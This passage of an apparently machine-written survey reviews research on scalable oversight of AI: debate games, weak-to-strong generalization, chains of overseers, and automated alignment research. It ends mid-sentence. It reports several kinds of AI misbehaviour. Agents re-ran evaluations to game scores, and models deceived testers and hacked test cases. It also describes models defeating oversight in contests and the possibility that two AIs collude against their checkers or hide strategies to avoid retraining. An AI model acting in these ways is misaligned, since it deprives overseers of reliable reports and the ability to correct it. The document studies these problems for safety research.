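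Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an honest prover that can answer all the subclaims and split its claims in a *stable* way earns at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator that needs only somewhat more computation can limit the prover's average reward to an amount roughly proportional to how often its answers are right. Therefore, if these conditions hold for nearly all questions and training finds the best strategies, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

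In the second result, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims considered at a time. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims but about 10^90 for 100, so a real argument would have to be split over several levels. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that consults the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, not each one.

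### Stable and unstable arguments

A split is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the main claim. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, then the verdict on the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable split. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

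Suppose the question is whether most studies show that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one wrong study would overturn the majority, so ρ = 50. The argument with 100 steps is even less stable, with ρ = 100.

An honest prover can lose if its argument is unstable. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest estimator claims that one is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The honest prover then gains only 0.01 by challenging a step. A dishonest prover whose argument does have one false step gains the same amount 99% of the time. The two arguments can't be distinguished with reasonable effort, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject both. Their game stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but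 it also rejects sound arguments that depend on every step. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, but there may not be one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement, because people should distrust any argument that needs every one of a long series of imprecise judgments to be right. For mathematics, where long chains are unavoidable, they suggest having software check the proofs. Requiring stability is reasonable for questions settled by a mass of evidence, like whether a drug works. But claims about safety often depend on every part. A program has no back door only if none of its components contains one. For code, they suggest enough overlapping tests that no single test is decisive. This makes the argument more stable, but tests only cover situations that a person or model thought to try, and Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem is about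 the situations they missed.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

If an opponent can always find the flaw, the judge needs to see very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that to verify a computation made up of s simple logical operations, a judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits of the debate and the original input. For about a million operations, this is 23 bits. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other gives the 20-bit address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the disputed result and its two inputs. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

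*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the prover-estimator game for debaters with limited abilities. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent checks how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to it. A person judges the last subclaim.

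If a prover falsely claims that two-thirds of studies support its answer, at least a quarter of the studies it calls favourable are not, so a random pick from those studies has at least a 25% chance of finding a mislabelled one. More generally, if the chance of following a mistake down each level is at least 1/ρ, the chance of catching the prover after d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching a false claim. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking every claim at the third level would take 970,299 judgments.

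The new game has stronger guarantees than the old one. They hold for each individual question, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or estimate how likely each one is to be true.

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments can't be much lower. If the opponent and judge can learn whether a step is right only by asking for a human judgment, they need at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ judgments to keep the chance of error below e, whatever the rules of the game. For the argument with 100 steps and a 10% chance of error, this is at least 80 judgments. It could help if the opponent has some other way to recognise a flaw, but whether a game can make use of that is an open question.

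Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit using only one model, which they chose to avoid assuming that two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. If a result would stay the same when a small share ε of the human judgments behind it were wrong, the number of judgments needed to check it is roughly proportional to 1/ε. For example, if more than 5% of the judgments are wrong, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. But they cite a proof that some computations depend on every judgment being right, and then the verifier has to check them all. They suggest making results more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against human error, but a conclusion that rests on 100 steps still depends on every step being true.

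These theorems treat human judgments as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead allow the person to make mistakes when checking a model's claim. Extra checks then make it harder for a false claim to pass but also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose one failed check rejects a claim, and a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes. If every mistake makes a true claim fail, the claim will pass 20 checks about 67% of the time, but 190 checks only about 2% of the time. A stable argument may therefore need few judgments by the theory's standards but still too many for a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

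### Trying the game with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on the same collection of stories as the early debate experiments. The prover and the estimator both started as a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, and larger models made the final judgments. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the two settled into play that gave no information about the right answer. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

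Guan and Hou argue that ordinary training doesn't reliably find the strategies the theory predicts, and that model size is only part of the problem. Their point about training is plausible, since the theorem only proves that a good estimator exists. But such small models are weak evidence about what more capable ones would learn.

They did not set out to produce obfuscated arguments. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc came slightly closer in two tests. They told a model to defend a wrong answer, and a second model rejected most of these defences. But a model that defends a wrong answer may be able to locate the exact flaw in its argument, whereas an obfuscated argument works because nobody can locate its flaw. No well-known language-model experiment produces such arguments on purpose, though a less prominent one may exist. The main evidence that they occur in practice is still the human trials from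 2020, so it isn't clear how easily models would learn to build them.

### What a working game would leave unsolved

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model trained by debate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, not just to justify a finished product. The sketch is still useful here because it separates the success of the debate game from the other conditions that would have to hold for the model to be safe.

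One condition is good exploration: training must try enough strategies to find the best ones. Guan and Hou's models evidently didn't find them. If the cause is ordinary, such as small models or poorly chosen settings, fixing it looks easier than solving the original alignment problem. Developers may also be able to notice the failure, because the theory predicts how much reward a successful prover should earn. The problem looks much harder if a model deliberately avoids some strategies so that training won't change its aims. Developers would then have to detect or prevent those aims, which is a large part of alignment.

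The model must also stay honest in deployment. Debate training rewards honest answers to the questions that come up in training, and a model could behave differently elsewhere. Developers could continue the training during deployment, which would help against gradual changes but do little against a model that waits for a rare opportunity and needs only one. Christiano called this problem worst-case reliability, and debate doesn't seem to make it easier.

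Finally, the setting must tolerate some errors, because the theorem for the prover-estimator game allows a small share of wrong answers. This condition is easier to meet, since developers can choose where to use a system. They might use it for research that others will repeat before relying on it, and avoid uses where one mistake would be disastrous. But this restriction excludes many of the situations that worried Yudkowsky. A low error rate is also less reassuring if the errors are deliberate, because a model that is wrong on one question in 1,000 could choose the question where a wrong answer does the most harm.

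## Supervising each model with the one before it

In most of the experiments so far, an overseer judges a more capable model in a single step. But developers build models in a series, and each one could help people supervise the next, which need only be slightly more capable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, a smaller Gemini model judged the one in training. This is one step of supervision, while Christiano's case for amplification depends on the whole series of steps.

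### An argument by induction

In 2017, Christiano told Yudkowsky that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can build one with an IQ of 199. On this view, nobody ever has to align a very powerful system from scratch. They only have to preserve alignment while ability grows in small steps. The argument has the same form as a proof by induction, which mathematicians use to show that something holds for every whole number:

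1. People can align the first model without help from other models. This is the base case.
2. If one model is aligned, people can use its help to align the next, slightly more capable one.
3. Therefore, people can align every model in the series.

Leike and colleagues made the same comparison for recursive reward modelling in 2018, on the condition that errors don't build up from one model to the next. They called whether this condition holds an important open question. They pointed out that as the chain grows, people do less of the evaluation. The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the result, because the next model may handle an unchecked aspect in any way. They suggested having one model divide up the evaluation and another identify what the first had missed.

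A mathematical proof doesn't have to deal with accumulating errors, because a statement about numbers is either true or false. Alignment can be partial. As a simple illustration, suppose each model passes on a multiple r of its error rate, e, to the next model, which adds d of its own:

eₖ₊₁ = r × eₖ + d

If the first overseer is perfect and d is 1%, the error rate levels off at 2% when r is 0.5. After eight generations, it reaches 8% when r is 1 and 49% when r is 1.5. The error rate therefore stays low over a long chain only if each generation corrects some of the errors it inherits. Leike and colleagues hoped that groups of models, or models trained to look for mistakes, could do this.

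### The first link

Yudkowsky expected the chain to fail at the start. He argued that a learning system able to predict complicated human judgments must already be powerful enough to produce a capable agent inside itself, with its own aims, much as evolution produced people. The first model strong enough to help would then already be hard to align, leaving no aligned model to start the chain.

When another participant raised a version of this objection, Christiano replied that the first step needs only a subhuman AI similar to those that already existed. He argued that anyone who thought this step would fail should be willing to say either that people couldn't align such systems or that the systems couldn't usefully help.

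Later experiments have largely answered the question about usefulness by showing that models now find bugs that experienced programmers miss. It is less clear whether anyone can confirm that a model is aligned. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. A model misaligned in this way may still be a useful critic, but people need to know which parts of its work they can trust.

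The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, starts the chain with a more capable model, an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Anyone who can build an aligned superintelligence can also build this AI, so building it is no harder. He thinks it is much easier, though he accepts that people can dispute this.

If Carlsmith is right, supervising each model with the one before it removes some of the difficulty. But his logical point shows only that the first step is no harder than the whole problem, which Yudkowsky could accept. Carlsmith also expects that an AI able to escape human control could do expert-level alignment research. If so, systems useful for this research should arrive no later than dangerous ones, but the first useful system could still be dangerous.

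### Learning from a weaker teacher

Each later link requires a model to learn the right behaviour from an overseer that understands less than it does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. To see how well the larger model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers.

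"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained a larger model on a small model's labels and a copy of the larger model on correct labels. It introduced a measure called the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the small model and the copy that the larger model closed. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest.

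| Task | Performance gap recovered | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No improvement |

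The larger model nearly always did better than its supervisor, although training rewarded it for copying the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had much of the ability it needed for these tasks, so the labels only had to bring it out.

The result for preferences is the weakest and probably the most relevant to alignment, because developers use predictions of human preferences as the reward in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They measured how accurate the predictions were but did not train a model against them, which is when judge hacking would become a danger.

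Using intermediate models directly tests whether small steps help. The smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped with chess, where the main problem had been a wide gap between teacher and student. It did not help with preferences, because students recovered little even when the gap was small.

Burns and colleagues got larger gains on the language benchmarks with another method, which rewarded the larger model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student's predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's labels. But it also makes the result depend less on the supervisor's judgment and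 more on what the student had already learned, which is a risk if the student might have acquired the wrong aims.

Without this change, students with much weaker supervisors often improved early in training, then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Shi, Cheng and colleagues also found that strong models fit wrong labels too closely (*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*). As in the debate-training experiments, an overseer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

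Future models may copy human overseers' mistakes more easily than a small model's, because they will probably know a great deal about how people judge things. The models in this experiment had also read many examples of people doing similar tasks well, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out.

This experiment tests learning from poor supervision, not amplification, because the small model had no help with its labels. Burns and colleagues also distinguish improving human supervision from generalising beyond it. If models could learn everything they needed from poor supervision, amplification would be unnecessary. The result for preferences suggests they can't, or at least couldn't in 2023. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective,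 which is a reason to improve the weak model's labels.

### Helping the teacher first

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined the two approaches in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers while showing it arguments from a large model's debates. The small model then labelled new examples, and they trained the large model on those labels. This resembles one round of Christiano's loop, with debate as the amplification step and training on the labels as the distillation step.

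*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an earlier version in more detail. Two models debated for several rounds, one arguing that an answer was correct and the other that it was incorrect. The weak model read both sides' final explanations before labelling the answer.

Lang and colleagues found that debate helped the weak model extract reliable information from an untrusted strong model, and that the combined method gave better results on OpenAI's language benchmarks. Using several weak models together helped them make use of long arguments. This is encouraging because the help given to the overseer also improved the model it supervised.

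But Burns and colleagues had already got good results on the language benchmarks without helping the supervisor. An improvement on preferences, where their results were poor, would be better evidence about alignment. The weak model also learned to use the arguments by training on correct answers, so, as with Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, the method helps with harder questions only if that skill carries over to them.

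### Estimating the odds of a whole chain

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed, using contests between pairs of models. In each contest (Debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code or Wargames), one model acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat the oversight.

Engels and colleagues rated the models with *Elo ratings*, the chess system that Khan and colleagues used for their debaters. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point deficit gives it about 9%. For each contest, they gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected the contest rating to stay flat until general ability reached some minimum, then rise steadily, and finally level off once a model played as well as possible.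 Where the data showed no sign of levelling off, they fitted a straight line.

In Debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge of the wrong answer. This pattern is good for oversight, though Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ability to make no difference, since the two debaters argue against each other. On one of the four question sets, more capable judges did hardly any better. Each set had only 20 questions, and the result assumes that the debaters don't cooperate. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

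To calculate a chain's probability of success, Engels and colleagues divided the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system into n equal steps. Each system oversaw the next, and every step had to succeed. They multiplied the steps' probabilities of success for each n from 1 to 20 and chose the n with the highest product.

In the simplest case, general ability raises both kinds of contest rating equally. If D is the total gap, and A is the overseer's advantage in rating over an opponent of equal general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

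[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose A and D are both 600. The overseer then beats an equally capable opponent about 97% of the time.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 300 points | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 200 points | 91% | 75% |
| 5 | 120 points | 94% | 74% |
| 10 | 60 points | 96% | 65% |

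Narrower gaps make each step safer, but every added step is another chance to fail. When the final system is 600 points above the first overseer, three steps are best. When it is 1,200 points above, seven steps are best, and the chain succeeds only about 57% of the time.

Even if the gap between models is very small, the chance of success at each step can't exceed 97% in this example, because the overseer beats an equally capable opponent only 97% of the time. If overseers had no advantage over equally capable opponents, adding steps would only lower the overall chance of success. The induction works well only if overseeing is much easier than defeating oversight for two models of the same ability.

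Engels and colleagues used the lines fitted to their contests to estimate the best chance of overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer. Their estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances generally fall further as the final system gets stronger. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other three contests.

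I would not rely on the exact percentages. The studied models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so an estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The models also tried to defeat oversight only because their instructions told them to. Models that had learned to do so in training might be better at it.

### When the steps depend on each other

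Even fairly reliable steps make an unreliable chain. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The steps are not independent if the models share a weakness. If the same weakness causes every failure, all five steps may succeed or fail together, and the chain could succeed as often as 90% of the time, compared with 59% if the steps were independent. But when the chain does fail, none of the later overseers will detect it. This is a realistic concern because Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

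The steps are also not independent if one step changes the overseer for the next. The 90% figure might come from tests with a trustworthy overseer, and a model that has inherited a small, undetected flaw may do worse. If the chance of success falls from 90% to 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% over the five steps, the chain succeeds only about 32% of the time. But a more capable model might find a flaw that earlier ones missed, which developers could then go back and correct.

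Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink. They can't tell which from their contests, because they tested each step separately and never used one model to train the next.

### Automated alignment researchers

A model could also help align its successor by designing the training. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of this from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The test covered ten well-studied failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each method had about half an hour of training on a single chip.

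Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to improve the combined score without a significant loss of general ability. For all ten failures, the best method also did better than no training when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable.

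People chose how to measure the success of the methods the agents found. Chen and colleagues chose the failures to work on, partly because benchmarks could be used to test whether a method worked without relying on fallible human judgment. They then selected public benchmarks for these failures, manually inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one. The choice of measures made a large difference, since improvements did not generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark.

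Another experiment comes closer to one model supervising the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable according to a general index of ability. This early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

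This result is impressive for a training set of about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 had chosen its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. In these audits, a model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the responses. In the experiments on small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, following a separate rubric for each failure. Models can therefore do part of the measuring, but someone still has to decide what to look for and check that the judge is reliable.

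Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by evaluating the same method again to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. But the agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and a model that did could manipulate the evaluation.

Training that improves one measure can also make a model worse at something else. For all ten failures, the small models scored lower at following instructions after training with the best method. In five cases the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, which was still small enough to pass the check on general ability.

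Carlsmith expects people to be fairly good at judging alignment research they can test by experiment, as they are in other sciences. He is less confident about conceptual research, where often the only way to evaluate an idea is to think about it. He hopes that automating the experimental work will produce better tools for judging the conceptual work. Chen and colleagues' agents did experimental work with a clear score, so their success supports his greater optimism about experimental research.

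Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. These failures could become dangerous in a more capable model. For the induction to continue, each generation would have to help people find the next generation's new failures before there is a benchmark for them.

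## Which experiments test the claim

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could tell whether a method worked. A demanding test of the difficulty claim would also need an overseer who is less able than the model, not just less informed. The model would be trained to win the overseer's approval, and its reward would not depend on the correct answers. The scheme would run through several levels, and some of the models would have hidden aims of their own.

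The table compares the main experiments in which a person or model judged or labelled another's work. "Assigned" means the researchers told a person or model to mislead the overseer, for example by defending a wrong answer. A dash means there was no training or selection. The table lists any test of whether help makes an overseer more accurate under objection 2, a generous reading of that objection.

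| Experiment | Overseer less able? | Trained against the overseer? | Correct answers kept out of the reward? | Several levels? | Hidden aim? | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, toy problems | Yes | Copied its answers | Yes | Yes | No | 2, 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Less informed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1, 2 |
| Saunders and colleagues | No | No | – | No | Assigned | 4 |
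| McAleese and colleagues | Partly | Critic only | Partly | No | Assigned | 4 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | In one test | No | – | Yes | No | 2 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes | No | – | No | No | 2 |
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Less time | No | – | No | Assigned | 2 |
| Michael and colleagues | Less informed | No | – | No | Assigned | 2 |
| Khan and colleagues | Less informed | Selection only | Yes | No | Assigned | 3 |
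| Carro and colleagues | Less knowledgeable | No | – | No | Assigned | 2 |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Yes | No | – | No | Assigned | 2 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes | No | – | No | No | 2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | – | No | No | 2 |
| Wen, Zhong and colleagues | Less time | Yes | Partly | No | No | 3 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Assigned | 3 |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Less informed | Yes | Yes | No | Assigned | 3 |
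| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Assigned in some tests | 3 |
| Burns and colleagues | Yes | Copied its labels | Yes | In some tests | No | 5, slightly |
| Lang and colleagues | Yes | Copied its labels | Yes | No | Assigned | 2 |
| Engels and colleagues | Varied | No | – | Calculated only | Assigned | 3, 4 |

Eleven of the 20 experiments are relevant to objection 2. They mostly measure how often an overseer is right on questions whose answers can be checked, which tests whether amplification increases competence. Amplification can't work unless it does, and in 2018 there was real doubt that it would. But a system can become more competent and still be misaligned. If a judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% with help from models that aren't rewarded for misleading it, we still don't know what would happen if they were rewarded for its mistakes.

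Researchers trained models to win the overseer's approval in only six experiments, and in one of those, CriticGPT, they trained only the critic this way. Only Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also used a less able overseer and a reward that didn't depend on correct answers. Even they used correct answers to discover that debate needed a limit on the length of critiques. Burns and colleagues came close to meeting all three conditions, but they trained their larger models to copy a teacher's labels rather than win its approval, and the teacher had learned from correct answers.

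None of these experiments ran the full loop of amplification and distillation more than once with language models. The toy experiments of 2018 repeated it, but with a hand-written program as the overseer. Lang and colleagues completed one round. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's recursive models delegated work through up to three levels, but no overseer judged them. Christiano's argument by induction depends on small failures of alignment not growing from round to round, and these experiments provide almost no direct evidence about whether they grow.

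Researchers assigned all the hidden aims in these experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used a model that had been trained to sabotage code, but only to test a detector. Real models also misbehave without being told to. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, lead author of the recursive reward modelling proposal, recalls that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases". Models that audit other models, which are a kind of amplification applied to real systems, can catch some of this misbehaviour, but nobody has a list of what they miss.

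The experiments relevant to objection 4 mainly used flaws that people had planted or requested, rather than unforeseen ones. Objection 5, which is about departures that no test reveals, is no better tested. Burns and colleagues' larger models departed from their teachers, usually for the better, but the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers.

### From weak models to strong ones

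Even an experiment with a perfect score in every column would be hard to generalize from, because the models it tests are weaker than the ones people worry about. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that some problems will first appear only in models capable enough to be dangerous. For example, a model that cannot overpower its operators never has to decide whether to try. Researchers can train a model to choose well in a toy version of that situation, but he expected such training to produce shallow patches that would break in a much more capable system.

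Christiano's reply from the same year, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, separates two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often conflated. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but disagreed that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. As in his argument by induction, he expected ability to grow gradually, not in one big jump from safe models to dangerous ones. He also thought researchers could study deception in advance.

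Leike described an asymmetry in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). If people can't align today's models, they shouldn't expect to align stronger ones, but succeeding on "easy mode" doesn't mean they will succeed on hard mode. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on very capable models. If it would work on them, it has a 90% chance of passing a test on weak models, and if it wouldn't, it still has a 60% chance of passing. Then

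chance after a pass = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

chance after a failure = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20%

A pass raises the estimate from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. If the researchers tuned the method with correct answers that a real overseer wouldn't have, a method that is bound to fail is more likely to pass the test. If its chance of passing is 80% instead of 60%, a pass raises the estimate only to about 53%.

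Results for models of several sizes are more informative than a single passed test, but a trend across sizes can stop abruptly. For example, Kirchner and colleagues' training worked with a wide range of small verifiers but failed with the smallest.

Failures also generalize poorly, but for a different reason than successes. A failed experiment counts against one protocol, which researchers can change. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often objects to a particular way of carrying out an idea, although future researchers will get to choose the details. He added that Yudkowsky is much more open-minded about what future AIs might think of to cause trouble than about what future people might think of to prevent it.

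The history of debate supports Christiano here. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, but later experiments found one. Debate training also worked only after researchers let the critic learn and limited the length of its critiques. If ten protocols each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. After one fails, the chance that at least one of the other nine works is still 61%.

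But protocols often fail for the same reason, and then one failure makes the others less likely to work. A theorem can sometimes show that protocols share a weakness when an experiment can't. Li and colleagues' lower limit on the number of human judgments, for example, covers every set of debate rules that meets its assumptions. Showing that amplification can't work would take more results of this kind, with assumptions that clearly fit real systems. Trying many protocols also helps only if people can recognise the one that works, which depends on whether they can judge the results.

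### Whether people can check the outputs that matter

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people couldn't work out all the consequences of an AI's plan by reading it if the plan was the kind he thought necessary. He thought an AI would have to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, which he called a *pivotal act*. People can't currently do this themselves, so the plan would have to rely on knowledge that people lack. If people could work out all its consequences, the system that wrote it would be too weak to be of much use.

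He compared this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know. In the terms of the debate experiments, this is a gap in ability, which quotations can't close.

He also did not expect a second AI to solve the problem by checking the first, because two sufficiently capable systems might cooperate against the people relying on them. The first AI could hide something in its plan that also benefits the checker, giving the checker a strong reason to approve it. This objection applies directly to debate training, which assumes that the two sides really compete.

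Very little in the table counts against this argument. The overseers were judging answers to exam questions, summaries and short programs, and a wrong verdict did no damage. Yudkowsky thought people could probably solve alignment with a century of work and unlimited attempts, so he would expect a method to work in a harmless setting after many failed versions. The most vulnerable part of his argument is the claim that no sufficiently powerful plan is safe for people to use after checking it, because a single convincing example would refute it. His pessimism doesn't seem to have softened much. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving (gustaf's *Transcript*, 2026), he said he expects aligning superintelligence to be more or less beyond today's institutions, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

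Christiano thought Yudkowsky's claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking research and development is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also rejected the premise that one drastic act is necessary. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger by doing alignment research or showing convincingly that other systems are unsafe. People would then have to check many modest pieces of work, often with feedback from experiments, rather than one incomprehensible plan.

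On this view, Elasky and colleagues' experiment is evidence for Christiano's claim, because a judge used a critic's help well on puzzles it could rarely solve alone. It would count against the claim if, as tasks became harder, overseers did no better at checking work than at producing it, even with help. Weak judges in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' experiments sometimes came close to this on questions with no hidden text, although nobody had trained them to judge.

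Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that there is probably no fixed reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily capable AI to pursue as hard as possible. He was most hopeful about a reward that becomes smarter alongside the model it trains, which is what amplification is supposed to provide. In their training experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept the judge frozen. Kirchner and colleagues improved theirs between rounds, but with the help of correct answers. The arrangement Christiano found most promising is therefore still largely untested.

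"Easier" is also a weaker claim than "easy". If checking always takes a hundredth of the work, then checking something that took a million hours still takes 10,000. A commenter on *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, a post disputing Christiano's view, argues more narrowly that people might be able to check most properties of a system, but if their survival depends on even one property that is hard to check, they can't safely hand over the job of aligning it. This is a strong argument against relying on checking alone, but it doesn't show that such a property exists, or that better tools wouldn't make it checkable.

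By November 2026, Christiano was sounding less hopeful about existing methods. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he called current fixes "promising but partial". In an interview summarised in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his prediction that people will soon struggle to follow large parts of AI development and will have to rely on AI to review it, even though models can obscure what they are doing. Christiano doesn't concede Yudkowsky's point about circularity in these remarks, but they suggest he doesn't think the experiments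 so far have settled the matter in his own favour.

### Leike's case for assisted evaluation

Leike's 2022 essay, which he wrote while at OpenAI, gives the most detailed argument that people can use AI to help them check AI work. Like Carlsmith, he set the modest goal of building a model that can do alignment research. People would check what it produces and throw away whatever they can't evaluate rigorously. The plan could still work if the model didn't mention some flaws it knew about, provided people had some other way to find them.

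He drew evidence from everyday life as well as from experiments. Buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can judge work without redoing it. Bad products spread when checking is hard. For example, many nutritional supplements don't contain what the label claims, because few buyers can test them.

His figures for academic research are the most relevant. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, whereas four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on

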